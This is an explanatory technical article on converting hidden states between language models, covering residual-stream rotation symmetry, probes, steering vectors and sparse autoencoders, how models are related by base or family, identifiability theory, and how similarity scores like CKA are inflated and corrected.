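# Mapping hidden states between language models that share a base, a family or neither

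## Hidden states, the tools built on them, and how models can be related

A language model turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and transforms them step by step to predict what comes next. These intermediate vectors are the model's hidden states. Two models produce different hidden states for the same sentence, and researchers have tried to fit functions that convert one model's into the other's. Much of the interest comes from interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. Its tools operate on the hidden states of one particular model, and developers release new models often. With a good conversion, a tool built for an old model might work on a new one. The expected quality of a conversion depends partly on how the two models were developed, which their names don't reliably indicate.

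### From text to hidden states

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each with a number. The documentation of Keras' *Qwen3Tokenizer* lists two main parts, a vocabulary that pairs tokens with numbers and a list of merges, which are rules for joining short pieces into longer ones. Vocabularies differ a lot, even between successive models. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives 151,936 entries for Alibaba's Qwen3 model line and 248,320 for its successor Qwen3.5, with different numbers for the tokens. Two models may therefore split the same sentence in different places, so anyone comparing them has to first decide which vectors to match.

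The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. A layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector alone. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes a correction and adds it, so that for one token

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + f_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}, \text{earlier tokens})$$

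where $h_{\ell}$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $f_{\ell}$ is everything that layer adds. The running sum is the residual stream, a picture of the transformer that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Nelson Elhage's blog, Made of Bugs, has a programmer's version: a state with one vector per token position, all of the same length, which each layer takes in and updates. That length is the model's width. After the last layer an output head, one more matrix, converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

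### Why a vector from one model means nothing in another

The most obvious obstacle is a difference in width. The hidden state for each token has 2,048 numbers in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, so a vector from one does not fit the other. Matching widths do not make vectors interchangeable. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B both use 4,096 numbers per token, so a vector from either can be inserted into the other without a software error, but its numbers will be meaningless there.

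*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), a paper on shrinking models, proves a theorem that explains this. Let $Q$ be any orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation or reflection, which preserves lengths and angles. If we apply $Q$ to the output of every matrix that writes into a trained transformer's residual stream, and undo it at the input of every matrix that reads from the stream, each hidden state $h$ becomes $Qh$ but the model's predictions stay the same. The normalisation step between blocks divides a vector by its length, which $Q$ doesn't change, so the normalised vector is also just multiplied by $Q$. The first matrix of the next block cancels $Q$, the block computes the same numbers as before, and its last matrix applies $Q$ again. Adding the block's correction to the old vector therefore gives $Q$ times the original sum. This repeats in every block until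 the output head cancels $Q$ for the last time. (The proof covers RMSNorm, the normalisation in Llama and Qwen models. The older LayerNorm also subtracts a mean, which Ashkboos and colleagues first fold into the neighbouring weights.) *TopK-Guided* (2026) applies the same rotation once, offline, before thinning out a model's computation.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried the rotation on a 200-million-parameter model with a test loss of about 3.02. It changed the loss very slightly, by less than retraining with a different random seed does.

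They also found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values, whereas large values should spread evenly over all the coordinates if the choice of axes were wholly arbitrary. After ruling out normalisation and rounding error, they tentatively attributed this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each coordinate separately, so the choice of axes affects training. Even so, there is no reason to expect the same coordinates to stand out in two separate runs. A random starting point with its coordinates shuffled is as likely as the original, and Adam applies the same rule to each coordinate, so the shuffled start leads to the same trained model with its coordinates shuffled. Coordinate 700 of one model therefore has no connection to coordinate 700 of another unless the second model started from the first one's weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues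 (2025) based their *Independence Tests for Language Models* on symmetries of this kind.

### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that reads a concept from a hidden state:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

A researcher fits the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ on labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, mention a probe that detects when a model is about to answer incorrectly. Such a probe breaks in the rotated model, where the right direction is $Qw$ and the old $w$ returns a different number. A researcher who knows $Q$ can repair the probe with one multiplication. Otherwise, the researcher must estimate the relation between the two spaces or collect labels and fit the probe again.

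A steering vector $v$ changes a model's behaviour instead of measuring it. While the model runs, one adds the vector to a hidden state at some strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A common choice for $v$ is the average hidden state over texts that show a trait minus the average over texts that do not. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used vectors for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" behaviour in a Llama model.

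A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is more ambitious. It approximates the whole hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

The directions $d_i$ are the features, and on any given token almost all of the strengths $f_i(h)$ are zero. The dictionary has many more entries than $h has coordinates, reflecting the hypothesis that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Training pushes $\hat{h}$ towards $h$ while keeping the number of nonzero terms in the sum small. Researchers then read the texts on which each feature is active and try to name it.

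Refitting one linear probe takes little work if the labelled data still exist. Replacing a dictionary takes much more. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a crosscoder (a relative of the SAE that covers two models at once) with 131,072 features on 100 million pairs of hidden states, then ran an automated procedure to describe the features and steering experiments to check the descriptions. A dictionary trained afresh on the next model has its own numbering and may divide the space differently, so the descriptions have to be redone too. New models also arrive often. In *Heirloom*, Chen and colleagues count at least three changes to Apple's on-device model between mid-2025 and June 2026. They study personal adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on a user's own data, but the difficulty they describe would apply equally to a probe, because rebuilding requires the original labels, which may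 have been discarded by the time of the upgrade.

### Degrees of kinship

Shared weights give two models a common starting point for their coordinates, and models can share much else without sharing any weights. The main cases, with pairs of the sort that comparisons use:

| Relation | What the two models have in common | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same base | All weights descend from one saved checkpoint | Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 1.5; Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 |
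| Pruned descendant | The smaller model starts from part of the larger one's weights | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B |
| Distillation from outputs only | One model learns from the other's predictions, with no weights in common | Gemma 2 2B and its larger teacher |
| Same data, separate training | Text and tokenizer | Pythia 1.4B and Pythia 6.9B |
| New generation | The developer, and often some data and methods | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B; Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B |
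| Different families | Nothing documented | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B |

Models related by fine-tuning, which is further training from an existing checkpoint, can be recognised from their weights even after long further training. Zhu and colleagues take a feed-forward weight matrix from each of two models, pair every row of one with the most similar row of the other, and check whether the paired rows have the same position in both matrices. For independently initialised models, the pairing is random. The test identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. One of these models, the mathematics model Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. Each row is a list of weights over hidden-state coordinates, so the rows would be unlikely to match unless the coordinates had stayed largely in place.

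The Llama 3.2 1B and 3B models are often compared with Llama 3.1 8B, and these comparisons need care because the models are related. The model card, Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, states that Meta pruned the 1B and 3B models and then trained them partly on the logits (next-token scores) of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The card does not name the model that Meta pruned, but the release announcement, Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), identifies it as Llama 3.1 8B, from which Meta removed parts of the network in a single step. Using the weights, Zhu and colleagues matched layers of the 3B model to particular layers of the 8B model, and found that the 8,192 units in the 3B model's first feed-forward block came from throughout the original 14,336. The 1B and 3B models also test as related to each other. Pretraining on up to 9 trillion tokens may have moved the small models a long way from their parent, and only measurement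 can show how far. Because all three models share one line of descent, agreement among them is only weak evidence about models that started separately.

Distillation alone relates two models much less closely than fine-tuning, pruning or quantization does. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) used weights to score ancestry on small benchmark networks and on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Their scores perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from a group that held both independent and distilled models. Zhu and colleagues also classify a model as independent if it learned only from another model's outputs.

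Models can also share training text but not weights. Zhu's group trained two 7-billion-parameter models with the OLMo architecture on the same dataset, changing only the random initialization and the order of the data. The main tests did not link the two at any checkpoint up to 18 billion tokens. The Pythia models, a research suite in several sizes, share data, data order and recipe but not weights. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared them with other kinds of related models. They gave 32 models 250 factual prompts, passed a late hidden state through each model's own output head, kept the 20 top-scoring tokens, and measured the overlap between two models' lists. After they corrected for tokens that are common everywhere, the overlap was 0.35 for Pythia pairs, 0.33 for fine-tunes and their bases, 0.25 for successive generations from one developer and 0.17 for pairs with no documented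 relation.

The first two figures do not establish that shared data ties models more closely than shared weights. Each rests on three pairs, and the three fine-tunes are all DeepSeek models that went through a particular kind of reasoning training. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B overlaps with its base at 0.81 before correction, compared with at most 0.51 for any Pythia pair. The measure also uses each model's own head to read its hidden states instead of comparing coordinates, so two models can score high even if the numbers in their hidden states are nothing alike.

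Models of different sizes within one generation fall somewhere in between. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, call such pairs "same-series" and found that an existing weight comparison did worse than chance at telling them from unrelated models. They identified these pairs instead by comparing how the overall magnitude of the weight matrices rises and falls with depth, a coarser feature that reflects a shared recipe.

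A new version number can mean anything from a little extra training to a new network. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 has the same layers and vocabulary as Qwen3-4B, and further training changed only the weights. Qwen3.5-4B has 32 layers where Qwen3-4B has 36, and 24 of the 32 use a different kind of attention. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini kept the layer count and width of Phi-3.5-mini but has a vocabulary six times as large. Tests indicate that Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 were trained independently at 7B, as were Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 at 70B, although the architectures in each pair are similar enough to compare their weights directly.

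### Family and ancestry come apart

A family is a developer's line of models. A model's name usually identifies its family, but it is not a reliable guide to where the weights came from. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B by post-training Qwen3 8B Base on reasoning text generated by its own large model, DeepSeek-R1-0528. The result is a sibling of Qwen3-8B, since both were trained from the same base, and it has no weights from DeepSeek-R1-0528.

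A shared base model affects how results should be read. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In both comparisons, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in the Chinese model. The two Chinese models come from different companies, but both may well have inherited the trait from Qwen3 8B Base.

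Sudakov and colleagues present their study as one of independently trained models, and they fit maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models. But three of the seven are Llama 3.1 8B and two models pruned from it, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B, so an average over all 42 pairs includes six pairs of related models.

Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B. Vicuna 1.5 is a fine-tune of Llama 2, but Vicuna 1.1 tested as independent of it. DeepSeek's earlier R1 distillations come from several Llama and Qwen bases. The 7B one started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though its tokenizer and size alone would suggest the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) traces twelve further descendants of two of these distillations, with names like DeepScaleR, Nemotron-Research and Skywork-OR1. *Every Coin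 Has Two Sides* (2026) counts Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B as separate lineages despite their shared name, because neither was made by further training the other.

Ancestry does not account for every resemblance between models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports a geometric arrangement of categories that recurs across small models, and a preregistered test of whether common descent or distillation explained it. The two models in the test, OLMo-2-1B and TinyLlama-1.1B, were trained from scratch without a teacher. They ranked seventh and fifth of fourteen, above both Llama models and Gemma 2 2B, which all had teachers. At least some structure therefore appears without inheritance, which is why mapping between unrelated models might work.

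### What different kinds of evidence can settle

One way to use a tool built for one model (the source) on another (the target) is to fit a map between their hidden states. The map may be affine (a matrix plus an offset) or Procrustes (limited to rotation and reflection), and its error on text not used for fitting shows how well it predicts the target's hidden state from the source's. Similarity scores such as CKA can show that two models arrange the same inputs in similar ways, but they don't provide a map for transferring the tool. Mathematical proofs can establish conditions under which the two hidden spaces must agree up to a linear map, though real models may not meet those conditions.

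Even when a map's error is small, the target model may not be able to use the result, because later layers may depend on the part the map gets wrong. Stitching tests this by feeding the mapped states into the target's remaining layers and examining the predictions. A more direct test is to move an actual probe, steering vector or SAE to the target and compare it with the same kind of tool built natively there. Crosscoders, trained on both models together, can show which features the two share and which belong to only one, but each pair requires a new training run. For models from the same base, an easier experiment than any of these is to apply the old tool without a map and measure how much worse it performs.

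## Theory: when two models' hidden spaces should match up to a linear map

If two language models of the same width gave every next token the same probability in every context, a single matrix would turn the final hidden states of one into those of the other. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved this in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* for a class of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, under a mild condition. Real models never agree exactly, and the theorem does not extend to middle layers. Models from the same base should match for a simpler reason, which does not depend on their predictions.

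### Identical predictions

Nearly all language models turn the last hidden state into probabilities in the same way. Let $f(x)$ be the vector that reaches the output head after the text $x$, and let $g(y)$ be the head's weights for token $y$, a vector of the same length. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x) \cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x) \cdot g(y'))}$$

Hidden states enter this formula only through dot products with output vectors. We can therefore multiply every $f(x)$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $g(y)$ by the inverse of $A$'s transpose without changing the probabilities. Conversely, the theorem shows that if two models of equal width have the same probabilities, their final states must be related by an invertible matrix.

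The proof takes a few lines. Call the second model's functions $f'$ and $g'$, pick two tokens $a$ and $b$, and divide the probability of one by that of the other. The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

$$f(x) \cdot (g(a) - g(b)) = f'(x) \cdot (g'(a) - g'(b))$$

for every text $x$. Now choose as many token pairs as the hidden state has numbers. Make the difference vectors the columns of a matrix $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second, so that the equations become $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$. If both matrices are invertible,

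$$f'(x) = A f(x), \qquad A = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^\top$$

The matrix $A$ comes from the two output heads alone, so the same $A$ works for every text.

Roeder and colleagues call the existence of suitable token pairs the diversity condition. It requires at least one more token than the hidden state has dimensions, and output vectors that do not all lie in a smaller subspace. Language models easily meet the first requirement because their vocabularies are many times larger than their hidden dimensions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) applies the condition to only one model, whose final hidden states and output vectors must each span the whole space.

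If two models met these conditions, linear tools on the last hidden state would transfer exactly between them. A probe direction $w$ for the second model becomes $A^\top w$ for the first, and a steering vector $v$ from the first becomes $Av$ in the second. But $A$ need not be a rotation, so two directions that are perpendicular in one model may be far from perpendicular in the other. The theorem therefore supports fitting a general matrix, but gives no particular reason to use a Procrustes map.

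Roeder and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern in four sizes of GPT-2. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model, took hidden states from the last layer and three earlier ones, and computed how strongly the best-matched linear combinations of two models' states correlate. The correlations were much higher in the last layer than in the earlier ones. In separate experiments with image models, linear similarity rose with the amount of training data and the number of hidden units. The GPT-2 result agrees with the theorem but doesn't follow from it, because the four models have different widths and make different predictions.

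### What the theorem leaves out

The proof involves only the vector that the output head multiplies. Two networks could arrive at the same $f(x)$ by different routes, even with different numbers of layers, and the theorem would put no constraint on the states along the way. Nielsen and colleagues list identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem. It is a serious gap for interpretability, since researchers often attach probes and sparse autoencoders to middle layers. (In independently trained models, Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, found linear compatibility only in the last one or two layers.)

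The proof's first step equates the probability of a token in one model with the probability of the same token in the other, so it doesn't apply to models with different tokenizers. Differences in training data break this premise indirectly, because models that learn from different text learn different probabilities. Gorbett and Jana also list matching architectures among the theorem's requirements, but the proof doesn't need them to match because it treats $f$ as an arbitrary function.

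The two models need not have equal widths, but the linear map is then guaranteed for only part of the hidden state. Suppose that a model's hidden states have three numbers but its output vectors all lie in a plane. The component perpendicular to the plane never affects a prediction, so it can hold anything. A second model with only two numbers per state could make identical predictions without it. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved a general version that requires neither diversity nor equal widths. They showed that models with identical predictions are linearly related on the part of the final state that affects the output, while the remainder is unconstrained. They also showed that, under further conditions, certain linear properties hold in all such models or in none, such as the step from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".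 These guarantees don't extend to a probe that relies on the unconstrained remainder, because the second model may not contain the information the probe uses.

### Nearly identical predictions

Trained models never match exactly, so in practice the theory has to cover models whose predictions are only close. Researchers usually measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities, averaged over the first model's predictions. Ordinary training and most distillation minimise it, directly or in effect. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their final states.

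Their counterexample starts with a model whose output vectors all have length $\rho$, and in which the state for each text points closest to the output vector of its most likely token. To build the second model, they shuffle the output vectors among the tokens and move each text's state along with the vector of its most likely token, keeping the state's length and its angle to that vector. Both models therefore have the same most likely token for every text, but clusters of texts that were neighbours in the first model can be far apart in the second. As $\rho$ grows, both models put nearly all their probability on the most likely token and the KL divergence between them goes to zero, while the states do not change. In a simulation, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation between the best-matched linear combinations of the two models' states,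 which would be 1 for an exact linear relation, never rose above 0.001.

KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so it can stay small even when two models disagree sharply about rare tokens. If one model gives a token a chance of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, the disagreement adds less than a hundred-thousandth to the divergence but changes the difference in log-probabilities by almost 7. The proof uses those differences, which determine where the hidden states lie.

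Something similar can happen in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained an image classifier repeatedly with two-dimensional final states. In one run the cluster for trucks sat between automobiles and ships, and in another it sat between automobiles and horses. The two runs had almost equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean correlation of only 0.55. This is weak evidence about language models, because the divergence between the two classifiers was a fairly large 1.1 and two dimensions leave little room to place each of ten classes near all the classes it resembles.

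Stricter measures of closeness do guarantee that two models' final states are close to linearly related, provided the distance is small enough. The 2025 work uses a distance based on how log-probabilities vary, counting likely and unlikely tokens alike. Its bound is informative only when that distance is below $1/(2M)$, where $M$ is the width, or about 0.0001 for a model with 4,096 numbers per state. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that the guarantee also holds for a simpler distance, the root mean squared difference between the two models' logits after centring.

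They also worked out what a small KL divergence would imply if every token's probability stayed above some floor $\tau$:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4 (\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}$$

With Qwen3's vocabulary, the floor can be at most 1/151,936, so the multiplier is more than 86 million. The guarantee holds in theory, but no realistic pair of language models would be close enough for it to be useful.

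This matters for distilled models. In an experiment on bird images, a linear probe on the teacher's final states identified an attribute such as crest colour with 92% accuracy. Students trained to minimise KL divergence classified the birds as well as the teacher did, but probes on their states identified the attribute with only 6% accuracy, compared with 3% for guessing. Probes on students trained to match the teacher's logits reached 72% to 75%. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the logit-matching students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. The final states also had only ten dimensions, and the study did not include language models.

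The counterexample shows that good language models are not guaranteed to have related hidden states. It does not show that their hidden states are usually unrelated, and the GPT-2 comparison suggests that they aren't. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that something else in training, perhaps its early phase, pushes models towards similar solutions. Measurements are therefore needed to test whether capable models converge on a common representation, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes.

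### What separate training runs can change

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights. A feed-forward block multiplies its input by a matrix $W_1$, applies a nonlinearity to each resulting number (each neuron) separately, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_2$. If $P$ is a permutation, which only reorders the neurons, replacing $W_1$ by $PW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2P^\top$ leaves the block's output unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues such symmetries. Attention heads can also be reordered, and within a head, a change to the key weights can undo any invertible change to the query weights.

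All of these changes stay inside a block, so they leave the hidden states between blocks unchanged, though they would break a tool that refers to neuron 512 or head 7. Changing those hidden states without changing the predictions requires transforming the residual stream itself, for instance with the rotation that Ashkboos and colleagues used. *ARO* (2026) points out that the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share one rotation. So if two models differed only by such a rotation, a single Procrustes map would align their hidden states at every depth.

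RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, so a rotation that mixes coordinates with different gains changes the result. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the gains into the next weight matrix. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) found that if the gains stay in place, the only rotations and reflections still possible in general are those that reorder coordinates and flip the signs of some of them. With LayerNorm, the signs must either all flip or all stay the same, because the mean is subtracted. In Sweeney's tests, permitted transformations changed the logits of seven real models by at most 0.00013, while flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed its logits by 105.8.

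To test how much of the difference between two training runs such symmetries explain, one can move in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's and measure the loss along the way. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), the models in between typically perform badly when the raw weights are used. Theus and colleagues first aligned the neurons, the heads and the residual stream, using one orthogonal matrix for the whole stream, and then found paths with little or no rise in loss between independently trained GPT-2 models. This is some evidence about the middle layers, which the identifiability theorem doesn't cover, but only for models with the same architecture.

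Reordering coordinates and flipping their signs is not enough to map hidden states between models from separate pretraining runs. Sweeney fitted maps limited to these two operations between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models, and between two versions of TinyLlama. On new text, the maps predicted the target's hidden states worse than always guessing the average. Only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates kept the same match across different sets of prompts.

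### Why a shared base gives more

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little. Each matrix still reads from and writes to the same coordinates, so the identity map is a good first guess for mapping the original model's hidden states to the fine-tuned model's. A rotated or relabelled copy of the fine-tuned model would work equally well, but it is far away in weight space and its loss is no lower, so training doesn't push the weights towards it.

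This argument applies to every layer and does not require the two models to give the same probabilities. A chat model and its base can give very different probabilities after the same question, which violates the premise of the identifiability theorem, but their coordinates may still correspond. Whether they do depends on how far the weights have moved.

Sweeney's measurements support the identity map as a default. Across descendants of Qwen2.5, including a DeepSeek-R1 distillation, keeping the inherited coordinates gave 96.2% to 100% retention. Inferring the correspondence from hidden states can do worse than relying on ancestry. In a controlled test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, where Sweeney had recorded the true correspondence, directly matching the coordinates of two fine-tuned models recovered only 60.3% of them after 1,500 training steps.

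### Are the axes arbitrary?

If training were equally likely to produce any rotated version of a model, the individual axes of separately trained models would agree no better than randomly chosen axes. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, using 627 sentences and 12 models from six families, with Pythia-160M as the reference. They matched each coordinate of one model to the coordinate of the other with the strongest correlation, positive or negative, then measured each pair's correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated the procedure after randomly rotating one model's hidden states.

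The average correlation was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The gap was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and was positive in all 12 pairs. The axes agreed best, at 0.30, in a pair of Pythia-160M models trained from different seeds, but rotation reduced their agreement by about the same amount.

All 12 pairs include the same reference model, so they are not 12 independent confirmations. A second experiment compared Pythia models of five sizes with copies trained from another seed, at 29 points during training. The gap averaged 0.003 at the start, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end, and it grew at every size. So the preference seems to come mostly from training. De Varda and colleagues suggest the Adam optimizer as one possible cause, but they did not test this. Elhage and colleagues also suggested Adam as a possible cause of the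 extreme values in certain coordinates.

Rotation symmetry still holds mathematically, but training does not treat all rotations alike. The effect is small, since a random rotation keeps more than 90% of the agreement. Much of that agreement probably arises because each coordinate is matched to the best of hundreds of candidates.

de Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that would make the axes agree best. For all 12 models, it did far better on held-out sentences than the native axes. A good map between separately trained models therefore has to mix coordinates, and pairing them off one by one would waste much of what the models have in common.

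## Measuring similarity without fitting a map

Coordinates from separately trained models don't correspond one by one, but the distances between texts may still be similar. If two sentences about tax law lie close together in one model, they may also lie close together in another. Several similarity scores use this idea, and they require no training, only both models' hidden states on the same inputs. They are easy to misread, because two sets of unrelated random vectors can score 0.67 out of a maximum of 1 on the most popular one.

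### CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap

Suppose we run $n$ texts through two models and keep one hidden state per text. We stack the states as the rows of a matrix $X$ for the first model and $Y$ for the second, and subtract the average from each column. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

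where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent formula is easier to interpret. Let $K_X = XX^\top$ be the table of dot products between every pair of texts in the first model, and $K_Y$ the same table for the second. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\langle K_X, K_Y \rangle}{\lVert K_X \rVert_F \, \lVert K_Y \rVert_F}$$

where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The score is high when pairs of texts with a large dot product in one model also have a large one in the other. Both tables are $n$ by $n$, so the models can have different widths.

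Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses less information. For each text $i$, let $N_X(i)$ be the $k$ other texts whose states lie closest to it in the first model, and $N_Y(i)$ the same for the second. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k(X, Y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

CKA stays the same when one model's hidden states are rotated, reflected, all multiplied by the same number or all shifted by the same vector. Neighbour overlap based on Euclidean distance also stays the same under these changes, and under any other change that preserves each text's nearest neighbours. For example, stretching long distances more than short ones can lower CKA without changing any text's nearest neighbours.

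Both scores can change when hidden states are multiplied by a general invertible matrix, which is the relation that the identifiability theorem predicts between models with identical predictions. If one model's hidden states have 100 independent directions of equal variance, and a second model has the same states with one direction stretched tenfold, CKA is 0.20 instead of 1, even though a fitted matrix would undo the stretch perfectly. Real hidden states have a few coordinates with extreme values, so a low CKA doesn't prove that a linear map would fail.

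### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Interest in these scores grew after Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks converge on a common representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. In their main experiment, they ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through vision models and the captions through language models, then compared each item's ten nearest neighbours. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

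CKA gave them much less support. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes their remark that CKA showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. The evidence for their hypothesis, which is about representations as a whole, came mainly from a score that compares small neighbourhoods.

Two years later, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* with 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model. They found that a model's width and number of layers can both raise similarity scores without any real increase in similarity.

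### What unrelated models score

A null baseline is the score after shuffling one model's inputs, so that each text's state in the first model is paired with a random text's state in the second. For neighbour overlap, the baseline is $k/(n-1)$, because each text has $n-1$ possible neighbours and a random choice of $k$ contains, on average, that fraction of any given set. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01, regardless of the models' width.

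For CKA, consider the average of $K_Y$ over all possible shuffles. Shuffling moves the diagonal entries (each text's dot product with itself) among themselves, so on average each equals $\mathrm{tr}(K_Y)/n$, where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal. The rows of a centred table add up to zero, so the remaining entries must all average to the same small negative number. Multiplying this averaged table by $K_X$, entry by entry, and summing gives $\mathrm{tr}(K_X)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_Y)/(n-1)$. The expected score is therefore

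$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X \, \mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\, K)^2}{\lVert K \rVert_F^2}$$

which is the form that Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give. PR is the participation ratio, a measure of how many directions the states effectively vary in.

Now suppose that both models have width $d$ and that their states are independent and isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction, with variance 1. Each of the $n$ diagonal entries of $K$ is close to $d$, because it is the sum of $d$ squared numbers. The roughly $n^2$ other entries average zero, but their squares average $d$. So $\mathrm{tr}\,K \approx nd$ and $\lVert K \rVert_F^2 \approx nd^2 + n^2 d = nd(n+d)$, which gives

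$$\mathrm{PR} \approx \frac{nd}{n+d}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] \approx \frac{d}{n+d}$$

Two unrelated models with a width of 2,048, the width of Llama 3.2 1B, have an expected CKA of 2,048/3,048, or about 0.67, with 1,000 inputs and 2,048/12,048, or about 0.17, with 10,000. A raw CKA of 0.6 could therefore be strong evidence of similarity with 10,000 inputs but would be no evidence with 1,000.

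This happens because the diagonal of each table holds every text's dot product with itself, which is large and positive in every model, so the two diagonals match however the texts are paired. With few inputs, the diagonals make up much of the total. Debiased CKA leaves the diagonal out and makes a further small adjustment, which brings the expected score after shuffling to exactly zero.

Hidden states of real models are far from isotropic. If both models had a participation ratio of 50, the baseline with 1,000 inputs would be 0.05 instead of 0.67. The right correction therefore depends on the layers and texts, not just on width.

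Genuinely similar models get inflated scores too. Gröger and colleagues analysed two sets of states that share half their variance, with a true CKA of 0.25. If the number of inputs stays fixed while the width grows, the measured score rises towards 1.

Searching over layers is a second source of inflation. Researchers rarely know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every pair and report the best match. A 32-layer model and a 36-layer model have 1,152 pairs, and the highest of 1,152 chance scores will be well above the average. When Gröger and colleagues built artificial models from random numbers, the best raw score was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

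### The permutation correction

Their remedy is to put the shuffled data through exactly the same analysis as the real data. For the best match over all layers, it works like this:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers with the texts correctly paired, and keep the highest. This is the observed score.
2. Shuffle the order of the texts in one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers. Recompute every pair of layers and again keep the highest.
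3. Repeat step 2 at least 200 times, with a new shuffle each time.
4. Put the observed score and the shuffled scores in one list and sort it. For a 5% significance level and 200 shuffles, the threshold $\tau$ is the 191st smallest of the 201 values.
5. Report $(s - \tau)/(1 - \tau)$, where $s$ is the observed score, or zero if $s$ is below the threshold.

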